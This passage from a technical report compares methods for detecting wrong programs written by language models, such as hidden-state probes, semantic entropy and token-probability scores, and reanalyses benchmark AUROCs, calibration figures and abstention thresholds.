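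A probe that uses less of the hidden state may transfer better. Campos and colleagues adapted a technique that other researchers had proposed for this problem in question answering. They run the model on two programs, copy part of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run then gives the first one's answer. Training on many such pairs yields six directions in the hidden state that control the answer, and the probe uses only the position along those six.

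For Qwen3-Coder, this probe reached 0.81 after a change of language, significantly better than the 0.76 from the probability of "Yes". However, a simpler method that finds a single direction from pairs of correct and wrong programs reached 0.80, so the probe had no clear advantage over it. For gpt-oss, no trained method significantly beat the probability of "Yes".

The six directions were more useful for predicting whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" was right. After a change of language, their AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. On this task, no method transferred reliably between benchmarks. The ordinary probe, trained on LiveCodeBench to predict when Qwen3-Coder's answers were right, scored 0.48 on BigCodeBench.

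All these transfers are from one kind of code to another. A probe trained on trivia would face a larger change when used on code, because the prompt, the output and the meaning of "wrong" all differ. It would probably lose at least as much performance as a probe trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval.

### Correctness or difficulty?

As with token-probability scores, part of a probe's AUROC may come from recognizing hard problems, and the effect can be large. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then 90% of the wrong programs are in the hard half, and 90% of the correct ones are in the easy half. Suppose also that a score assigns one risk value to all programs in the hard half and a lower one to all programs in the easy half. A random wrong program gets a higher risk than a random correct one 81% of the time and ties with it 18%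 of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.90, even though the score cannot separate correct from wrong programs for the same problem.

Campos and colleagues checked for this by computing a second AUROC that compares only programs for the same problem. They also trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, as Di Cicco did. These are the results without any change of language:

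| State used by the probe | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the finished program | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| End of a question about the program | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that uses only the problem does as well overall as one that uses the finished program, so nearly all of the 0.90 AUROC could come from problem difficulty. This concern is much weaker for gpt-oss, where using the finished program raises the overall AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. The gpt-oss probe also ranks programs for the same problem fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but this falls to 0.62 when the language changes.

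*CodeTD* does not include the same test, but one of its experiments comes close. For each problem, the detector chose one of several programs that a model had written. A score that measures only the problem's difficulty would do no better than a random choice. With *CodeTD*, the share of correct choices rose by 12 percentage points on HumanEval and 7 on MBPP, averaged over five models. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, it rose from 39% to 57%. So the detector picks up something about the individual program, though not necessarily its logic, as some wrong programs are easy to recognize because they break off or repeat themselves.

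A probe could also use length as a shortcut, since longer solutions are more often wrong. Detectors that used only the length of the prompt or the program had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62 on HumanEval, far below *CodeTD*'s.

Style is harder to rule out. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the benchmark's reference solution with failed attempts by a language model. One of their examples is the HumanEval problem from the beginning of this report, about odd elements in even positions. The wrong program loops over the odd positions, while the reference solution is a single line. A direction fitted to such pairs might partly separate human style from a model's style.

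Small mutations avoid most of these differences. A mutation changes only one detail of a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used mutations to test probes on diffusion language models, which revise a partly hidden text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. They matched passing and failing programs by the kind of mutation, so detecting that the code had been edited shouldn't help a probe. For DiffuCoder-7B, the AUROC was 0.67 on mutated programs from MBPP+ and 0.69 on those from HumanEval+.

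These scores are modest, and they are probably a little too high because the researchers used the same programs to pick the best layer. They still suggest that the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond difficulty, length and general style.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether mutated programs would also make better training data. They paired each reference solution with versions containing a single fault and fitted a direction to the pairs. This direction separated new pairs of the same kind with 72% accuracy on HumanEval and 83% on BigCodeBench. But its accuracy in picking the correct program out of four ordinary candidates was only 48% on HumanEval, compared with 53% for a direction fitted to real failures, and 20% on BigCodeBench, which is below chance.

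A probe that can spot a planted fault may miss the mistakes that a model makes by itself. In pairs made by planting faults, the correct program is always the original, so the probe may have learned to detect edits that look out of place. A model's own wrong programs usually contain no such edit and can be natural implementations of a bad idea, as `first_n` is.

Even when a probe detects correctness, it may add little to the model's token probabilities. Miglani and colleagues compared probes with token probabilities on problems for which a model had written both passing and failing programs, so problem difficulty couldn't raise either score. For DiffuCoder, with only 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 and the average token entropy scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the log-probability of the program scored 0.703.

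## Comparing detector scores on question answering and on code

Most of the studies so far tested a few detectors on code alone. To measure how much worse a detector does on Python than on trivia, a study needs to use the same detectors, models and labelling procedure on both tasks. *OpenHalDet* comes closest to doing this.

### Same models, same samples, refitted detectors

Eight of the benchmark's 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SQuAD, test question answering. Two, HumanEval and MBPP, test coding, and the rest cover tasks such as mathematics, summaries and tool use. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered every prompt. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered the prompts from seven datasets, including both coding ones.

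For each prompt, the model writes one main answer and five more samples at a temperature of 1.0. Li and colleagues save these with their token probabilities and hidden states, and all 16 detectors use the same saved data. GPT-4o-mini labels the main answers. Any detector that needs training is trained from scratch on each dataset, so the results show only whether the methods transfer from question answering to code.

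The benchmark uses modified versions of some detectors. MIND, which uses hidden states, originally created its own training labels, but here it is trained on labels of correct and wrong answers. The appendix to *OpenHalDet* likewise describes the semantic entropy probe as an ordinary logistic regression fitted to correctness, not to disagreement between samples. A good score for this probe is therefore no evidence that the original version, which needs no labeled answers, works on code.

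### The averages

The table gives average AUROCs for the eight question-answering datasets and the two coding datasets. The last two columns are averages over the four main models. SelfCheckGPT has two rows because the benchmark includes two versions of it.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, code | Qwen3-8B, questions | Qwen3-8B, code | Four models, questions | Four models, code |
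|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Neural network on a hidden state | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MIND | Neural network on two hidden states | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| PRISM | Neural network on hidden states from a guiding prompt | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's grade for its own answer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
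| Semantic entropy probe | Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Contradictions between samples | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Word embeddings of samples | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| LN-Entropy | Average log-probability of samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
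| SAR | Log-probabilities weighted by similarity | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Lexical similarity | Shared wording of samples | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples grouped by an NLI model | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore | Spread of the samples' hidden states | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
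| ICR Probe | Changes in hidden states and attention | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states with guessed labels | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CCS | Contrasting pairs of hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The three detectors that score highest on question answering score 0.11 to 0.16 lower on code. The lowest-scoring detectors do almost as well on code, and EigenScore does better. As a result, the detectors' average scores across the four models range from 0.57 to 0.78 on question answering but only from 0.57 to 0.68 on code, and the trained probes lose much of their lead.

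Part of that loss may come from smaller training sets rather than from code itself. For Llama-3.2-3B, a probe has nearly 5,900 training answers on TriviaQA but only about 98 on HumanEval. However, SAPLMA still scores between 0.75 and 0.86 on TruthfulQA with fewer than 500 training answers. Perplexity, which needs no training, also drops by 0.09, so a shortage of training data can't explain the whole loss.

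The two versions of SelfCheckGPT score as expected from the experiments with DeBERTa. For Llama-3.1-8B, the NLI version drops from 0.74 on question answering to 0.55 on code, while the version that compares word embeddings drops only from 0.73 to 0.67.

A few figures in the full results look wrong. For Qwen3-8B, LN-Entropy and perplexity have identical scores on 13 of the 17 datasets, including HumanEval and MBPP. When the samples' probabilities are missing, LN-Entropy uses the main answer's probabilities instead, which rank answers exactly as perplexity does. The LN-Entropy scores for this model are therefore probably mostly perplexity scores. HaloScope has the same scores for both small Llama models on nine datasets, including HumanEval and MBPP, which looks like a copying mistake.

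The question-answering averages also include at least one very small dataset. All the detector scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, are consistent with a test set of only 64 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, or probably about 20 answers. SAPLMA scored 0.95 on HotpotQA, and without that dataset its question-answering average falls from 0.81 to 0.79.

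### HumanEval and MBPP apart

Averaging the two coding benchmarks hides how often they disagree. In each cell below, the HumanEval score comes first and the MBPP score second:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.78 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
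| PRISM | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.72 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| EigenScore | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.59 |
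| Semantic entropy | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

The ranking of detectors varies widely from model to model. On HumanEval, SAPLMA ranks first for Llama-3.1-8B but ties for ninth for Qwen3-14B. The semantic entropy probe ranks first for Qwen3-14B but 16th out of 17 for Qwen3-8B. On MBPP, EigenScore ranks first for both small Llama models (tied with the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT for one of them) but 15th for Qwen3-14B.

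Li and colleagues conclude that a detector's effectiveness depends on the task and the model. That may well be true, but rankings like these on code would also arise if the detectors were about equally good and the test sets were too small to rank them.

### What 33 programs can show

HumanEval's test set has only 33 programs. For Llama-3.1-8B, all 17 scores are consistent with 230 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. Since 230 is 10 × 23, the set seems to contain 10 programs with one label and 23 with the other, but either group could be the incorrect programs.

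If $n_w$ programs are wrong and $n_c$ are correct, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_c-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_w\,n_c}}$$

With $A = 0.70$, this gives 0.105 if 10 programs are wrong and 0.095 if 23 are wrong. So a reported score of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.50 to 0.90.

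Li and colleagues resampled the test programs for Llama-3.2-3B and got intervals about as wide. SAPLMA's runs from 0.56 to 0.94 and self-evaluation's from 0.73 to 0.97, so even a lead of 0.09 for self-evaluation is weak evidence that it is the better detector. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the training, the sampling and the labelling, which the resampling doesn't repeat.

Verbalized confidence scored 0.565, and its interval, from 0.50 to 0.63, is much narrower than the others for a bad reason. These numbers are what one would get if the model had stated the same confidence for all but three of the 33 programs.

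MBPP is only slightly better. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on MBPP fit 1,316 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, or 28 × 47, which implies 75 programs. The scores of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B also fit 75 programs, but Qwen3-14B's don't fit any division of 75 programs into correct and incorrect. MBPP's training split has 374 tasks, and 75 is about a fifth of that, so the benchmark probably used tasks from that split. With 75 programs, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.70 is about 0.06.

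### What reversing a score adds

Li and colleagues apparently reverse any ranking with an AUROC below 0.5. They choose the direction afterwards because a method's raw scores may point in different directions on different tasks, and the benchmark should measure how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Of the 170 AUROC scores on HumanEval and MBPP, 38 lie between 0.50 and 0.55 and none is lower. Without reversal, some detectors this close to guessing should have scored just below 0.5.

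We can work out what this does to a detector that knows nothing. If its scores are random and have no ties, its AUROC before reversal averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_w+n_c+1}{12\,n_w\,n_c}}$$

For 10 and 23 programs, $\sigma$ is 0.111. Reversal turns every result below 0.5 into one equally far above it. The average distance from 0.5 is about $0.80\,\sigma$, or 0.089, so the useless detector averages 0.59. On MBPP it averages about 0.56. With TriviaQA's 1,964 answers, reversal adds only about 0.01. Because it adds more on code, reversal makes the drop from questions to code look smaller than it is.

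The next table compares the average of all 17 published scores for each model with the average expected from random scores. We assume the same split for Qwen3-14B on MBPP as for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | HumanEval, published | HumanEval, random | MBPP, published | MBPP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
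| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

For Qwen3-14B on HumanEval and Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the detectors as a group do no better than random numbers. The other averages are harder to judge because all the detectors for a model score the same programs and many use similar signals, so chance tends to raise or lower their results together.

Some of the results are too good to be luck. After reversal, about one useless detector in twenty would reach 0.72 on HumanEval, and the same share would reach 0.64 on MBPP. Among the 85 combinations of detector and model, 0.2 would be expected to reach both scores by chance, but six do. Four are for Llama-3.2-3B (self-evaluation, EigenScore, SAPLMA and lexical similarity). The other two are LN-Entropy for Llama-3.1-8B and the semantic entropy probe for Llama-3.3-70B. The same probe narrowly misses reaching both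 scores for Qwen3-14B.

So the benchmark contains evidence that several methods transfer to code, mostly for one small model, but it doesn't show whether high scores indicate wrong programs or correct ones. EigenScore's 0.78 on MBPP might mean that wrong programs come with widely spread hidden states, as the method assumes, or with tightly bunched ones. A user who wrongly assumes the former would review the correct programs first.

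Reversal is most misleading for a trained probe. Training is supposed to determine whether a high score indicates correct or incorrect code, so a probe that ranks new programs backwards has failed. An AUROC of 0.35 from such a probe would still appear in the results as 0.65.

### A detector for models it has never seen

*CHORD* tests a detector across models rather than across tasks. It trains the detector on the hidden states of models from two of three families (Llama, Ministral and Qwen) and tests it on a model from the third. It uses eight models and seven benchmarks, of which only MBPP is about code.

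An ordinary probe trained on one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's, because the numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models. In a preliminary experiment on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on one model's hidden states had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on the other's, which is about chance.

They then tried relations between tokens in place of the raw states. For two tokens $t$ and $u$ in the same layer, with hidden states $h_t$ and $h_u$, the relation is

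$$R(t,u) = e^{-|t-u|/\tau}\,\lVert h_t-h_u\rVert$$

The first factor weakens the relation between tokens that are far apart in the text, at a rate set by the constant $\tau$. The second factor is the distance between the two hidden states. The method uses the relations as weights to average the hidden states, which it first maps to a common size for all models.

With these features, the AUROC on the unseen model rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. That is about as good as perplexity (0.63) and worse than semantic entropy (0.75), neither of which needs training.

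The researchers also checked whether answers with similar features in one model also had similar features in the other. For each of 5,000 answers, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was 3% to 11% for raw hidden states and 17% to 30% for the token relations, compared with 0.2% expected by chance.

The full detector extends this from pairs of tokens to a graph in which each node stands for a block of the hidden state's numbers at a particular layer and token. It learns the strength of each connection instead of using a fixed formula. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the source models as unseen, which should favour signals that work across models. *CHORD* claims better results on unseen models than earlier detectors. But its design uses the same task for the source and unseen models, so it gives no reason to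 expect a detector trained on trivia to work on Python.

The untrained baselines are useful for checking the other benchmark, MBPP, because both studies ran some of the same methods on MBPP programs from the two small Llama models. *CHORD* apparently doesn't reverse scores that fall below 0.5, since it reports one of 0.49. It also gives each benchmark its own column, so a gain on trivia can't hide a loss on code. Five of the six untrained methods score lower on MBPP than on any of the other six benchmarks, with both models. Semantic entropy drops only slightly, from an average of 0.70 on the four question-answering sets to 0.66 on MBPP.

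The two studies differ on which methods work well. For Llama-3.2-3B on MBPP, EigenScore has an AUROC of 0.78 in *OpenHalDet*, while semantic entropy has 0.55. In *CHORD*, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.66. Only the *OpenHalDet* results would give a user a clear reason to choose EigenScore over semantic entropy.

### The conflict over semantic entropy

The semantic entropy scores on code in *OpenHalDet* are hard to reconcile with those of Bouchard and colleagues. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy averages between 0.57 and 0.67 on code, depending on the model. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, an NLI model put nearly all programs for a task in one group, and semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on Python and Java, except for one model on Python.

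Small test sets and reversal could explain most of that. A useless detector would average about 0.57 over the two coding benchmarks, and semantic entropy scores 0.57 for Qwen3-14B and 0.58 for Llama-3.2-3B. A useless detector would reach each of semantic entropy's five MBPP scores at least one time in ten. Its two best scores, 0.74 and 0.72 on HumanEval, would each occur by luck about once in 20 to 30 tries. By contrast, the Python results of Bouchard and colleagues rest on 1,055 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 0.035 either way for GPT-4o-mini.

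However, reversal can't explain the 0.66 in *CHORD* if that study doesn't use it. For both of the higher results, a language model labelled the programs by comparing them with reference solutions, whereas Bouchard and colleagues ran unit tests. The labelling could have raised the scores if the language model rejected programs because they looked unusual, since an NLI model is probably also more likely to separate samples that look different. Random labelling mistakes would instead pull scores towards 0.5.

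*The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, reports a similar effect in question answering, where some evaluations mark answers by their overlap in wording with a reference. Under measures closer to human judgement, the scores of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. The effect on code may be smaller, because a language-model judge is less crude than counting shared words, but neither benchmark has measured it.

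The way the samples are used in the calculation probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. Li and colleagues use five samples per prompt, while Bouchard and colleagues group the original program with ten. With fewer samples, the method is less likely to detect a disagreement. Li and colleagues also weight each sample by its likelihood, which usually made detection worse in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments.

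The choice of NLI model might matter more. Li and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with RoBERTa, a similar model, because the DeBERTa version they wanted didn't run on their system. The language models they tested are also much smaller than the commercial ones in the other study. Small models may produce more broken or rambling samples, which an NLI model could tell apart without being able to interpret code. The paper doesn't report how many groups RoBERTa formed, so readers can't tell whether it avoided the collapse into a single group.

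On balance, the near-chance results are more believable for ordinary semantic entropy on working Python code, because they cover far more problems and use labels based on tests. Anyone with the stored programs could settle much of the disagreement by running the HumanEval and MBPP tests on them and recomputing the AUROCs without reversal. If semantic entropy still scored about 0.65 on several hundred programs, the explanation based on labels would be wrong.

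## Setting a threshold and choosing a detector

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks programs, but a user also has to decide what to do with each one. They can accept the program and run it, send it to a person or a stronger model for review, resample (ask the model for another program), or withhold the answer. Each boundary between these options needs a threshold. A team might accept programs with a risk score below 0.1, review those between 0.1 and 0.6, and withhold the rest.

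If the score is a real probability, the first boundary should depend on how much time a review takes and how much time a missed error wastes. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and always finds the error, while a wrong program that gets through wastes three hours. Accepting a program that is wrong with probability $p$ then wastes $180p$ minutes on average, so a review is worthwhile if $p$ is above 10/180, or about 6%.

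Resampling until a program passes the detector is risky when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong programs and falsely flags 30% of correct ones. On a problem that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten, 79% of the programs that pass will be wrong, because the model writes so many more wrong programs than correct ones. Withholding the answer after a few flags would be safer. Resampling also makes little sense with functional entropy, which gives every program in a batch the same score.

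### The same detector at different base rates

Suppose the same detector scores 1,000 programs, of which 400 are wrong. It flags 280 wrong programs and 180 correct ones, so 61% of its flags are right. If 50 of the programs are wrong instead, it flags 35 of those and 285 correct ones, so only 11% of its flags are right.

| Programs that are wrong | Programs flagged | Flags that are right | Accepted programs that are wrong |
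|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 40% | 46% | 61% | 22% |
| 9% | 34% | 19% | 4% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% | 2% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row. If the scores of correct and wrong programs followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.77, which is typical of the better detectors in this report.

In the last row, a reviewer has to read about nine flagged programs to find one error. For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, the detector would have to flag no more than 3.7% of the correct programs while still catching 70% of the wrong ones.

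The top row uses the base rate of GPT-4o-mini on SQL. Most of the accepted programs in that row are still wrong, and even a considerably better detector wouldn't make the output safe to use. In such cases, Bouchard and colleagues advise choosing a better model instead of filtering the output of a weak one.

### Calibration

The cost calculation above works only if the scores are calibrated. A confidence score is calibrated if, among programs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of the deviation is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the programs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct programs in each bin, and averages the gaps:

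$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of programs in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 50 programs have an average confidence of 0.9 and 40 of them are correct; 30 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 18 are correct; and 20 have an average confidence of 0.3 and 10 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.09.

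According to Bouchard and colleagues, Spiess and colleagues (2024) found that confidence scores based on token probabilities are better calibrated for code than verbalized confidence. The newer results of Bouchard and colleagues support this for some token-probability scores but not for others. These are the lowest and highest ECEs over their five models:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
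| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.02–0.35 | 0.36–0.47 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.39–0.82 | 0.21–0.30 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.08–0.54 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.06–0.30 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.41–0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.09–0.35 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.32–0.50 |
| Functional entropy | 0.04–0.15 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Functional sets confidence | 0.02–0.11 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.08–0.16 |

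Minimum token negentropy has a lower ECE than verbalized confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language, but length-normalized sequence probability does in only 5.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, the length-normalized score has an ECE of only 0.015, but its AUROC is 0.58. The ECE is low because the score tends to be high whatever the model writes, and 91% of this model's Python programs are correct. A detector that gave every program a confidence of 0.91 would have an ECE of about zero and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The minimum token probability has an ECE of 0.82 on the same programs, since almost every program contains some improbable token, but its AUROC is higher, at 0.76.

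It is harder to get a good Brier score by giving every program the same confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $a$ of the programs is correct, a constant confidence of $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, and a useful detector should score lower. On Python, functional entropy scores lower than this constant for every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro, where it scores 0.10 and the constant scores about 0.08. On Java, it scores worse than the constant for four of the five models. Bouchard and colleagues write that their functional scores "often serve as reliable probability estimates", which is reasonable for Python but not for Java.

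With enough labelled programs, a user can correct poor calibration by replacing each score with the share of correct programs in its bin. This hardly changes the order of the programs, so it can't help a detector that ranks badly. The correction also becomes outdated when the base rate changes. If the detector still catches the same share of wrong programs and falsely flags the same share of correct ones, the user can update the odds that a program is wrong:

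$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong programs. For a flagged program, this turns a risk of 61% at a base rate of 40% into a risk of 11% at a base rate of 5%, as in the example above.

Those shares often change. Ravuri, who scores a task by the share of programs in the largest group, used thresholds between 0.34 and 0.57 on LiveCodeBench but between 0.70 and 0.84 on HumanEval. GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes on HumanEval, which might allow a looser threshold, but it also wrote all the HumanEval programs. Half of the LiveCodeBench programs came from another model, which makes it harder for programs with the same mistake to form a large group.

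### Strong models make few mistakes on HumanEval

In Ravuri's experiments, GPT-4o has a pass@1 of 84.9% on HumanEval, or about 25 wrong programs if it writes one per problem. Qwen3-Coder-30B produces only nine. Neither is among the strongest models any more, and better ones probably produce even fewer.

The standard error formula in the previous section gives a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 a margin of error of about 0.11 either way with 25 wrong programs and 0.18 with nine. A model that solved 98% of the problems would leave three wrong programs and a margin of 0.30, so the test could hardly distinguish an excellent detector from a useless one. Sampling 20 programs per problem doesn't help much, because most of the additional wrong programs are attempts at the same few problems.

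The remaining failures are also less representative, because a larger share of them probably comes from unclear task descriptions, especially on MBPP. Detectors are poorly suited to catching such failures.

HumanEval and MBPP are still useful for checking that a detector runs properly, especially with a small model that makes plenty of mistakes. But results for a small model are weak evidence of how the detector will perform on a stronger one, whose mistakes may be more consistent. Harder problems are better for testing a detector for a strong model. In experiments by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 83% of LiveCodeBench, which leaves well over a hundred wrong programs.

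Setting a strict threshold takes even more data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted programs are wrong, a user needs 149 accepted programs, all of them correct. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the detector will reject some of the programs, so fewer than 149 may be left.

### What withholding answers achieves

Coverage is the share of tasks for which the user gets a program. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and the share of returned programs that are wrong.

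Ravuri's thesis reports that functional clustering cut the error rate of returned answers on LiveCodeBench from about 65% to 2%, and to 0% at a stricter threshold, with 15.6% of the prompts still answered. An article on the same work, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), gives the 2% figure as "under 2%".

These results leave out seven tasks that accept several different outputs. The numbers of correct answers on the other 212 are:

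| Rule | Correct answers returned | Share of the 212 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen program | 74 on average | 35% |
| A program from the largest group, no threshold | 108 | 51% |
| The "2%" threshold | 78 | 37% |
| The "0%" threshold | 33 | 16% |

The looser threshold removes nearly all of the errors that result from always returning a program from the largest group, but it also withholds 30 correct programs, while the stricter threshold withholds 75.

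The 2% doesn't quite fit the thesis's own counts. A third threshold, for an error rate of at most 1%, returned 54 correct answers. A single error among so few answers would exceed 1%, so this threshold should have allowed none and matched the 0% threshold. Ravuri probably divided the errors by the number of all tasks instead of the number of returned answers. In that case, the 2% threshold let through two to four wrong programs, and the error rate among returned answers was between 2.5% and 4.9%, still far below 65%.

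The 0% is even less certain, because with no errors in 33 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 9%. Ravuri also appears to have chosen the thresholds on the same tasks he used to measure the errors, which makes the results look better than they would on new tasks.

The choice of denominator also affects his comparison of models. He set each model's threshold so that it returned as many correct answers as it would get on average without any filtering, then counted the wrong answers it still returned. We add the error rate among returned answers in the last column:

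| Model | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Wrong among returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 4.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 9.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 11.9% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 9.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 12.3% | 36% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have similar error rates among the answers that users would see. Ravuri calls GPT-4o "the clear winner" because it gave wrong answers on less than half as many tasks as any version of GPT-4.1, but it also answered far fewer tasks.

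Sharma and David tested a threshold on semantic entropy with symbolic grouping, using programs GPT-3.5 wrote for LiveCodeBench. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. Most programs were wrong, so they removed some of the wrong ones to get a more balanced set. They chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on one half of the data and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

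A threshold on semantic entropy correctly accepted or rejected 81.2% of programs when the entropy used token probabilities, and 77.8% when it gave all programs equal weight. A threshold on the model's probability for its own program was right for only 36.5%. Most of the errors with semantic entropy were rejections of correct programs, which accounted for 17.5% and 20.3% of all programs, respectively.

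Sharma and David also report that only 0.01% of the decisions were false positives, meaning wrong programs that the method accepted, though their introduction gives 0.02%. Neither figure can be right as printed, because LiveCodeBench had 831 problems at the time and even one false positive would be 0.12%. The 0.01 may be a fraction, meaning 1%, that was printed with a percent sign by mistake. Reading it as 1% would also bring the percentages in each row closer to a total of 100.

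If so, and if half of the programs in the balanced set were wrong, about 3% of the accepted programs were wrong. If 70% of the programs were wrong, which is more typical for such a weak model, the same threshold would leave nearly 7% of the accepted programs wrong. Removing wrong programs from a test set therefore makes an abstention rule look safer than it will be in use.

### What the detectors cost

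Li and colleagues timed their detectors on up to 100 examples each from four datasets, including MBPP, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B. These are some of the average times:

| Detector | Extra outputs per example | Seconds for up to 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| MIND | 0 | 84.3 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 173.9 |
| SAR | 5 | 5.1 |
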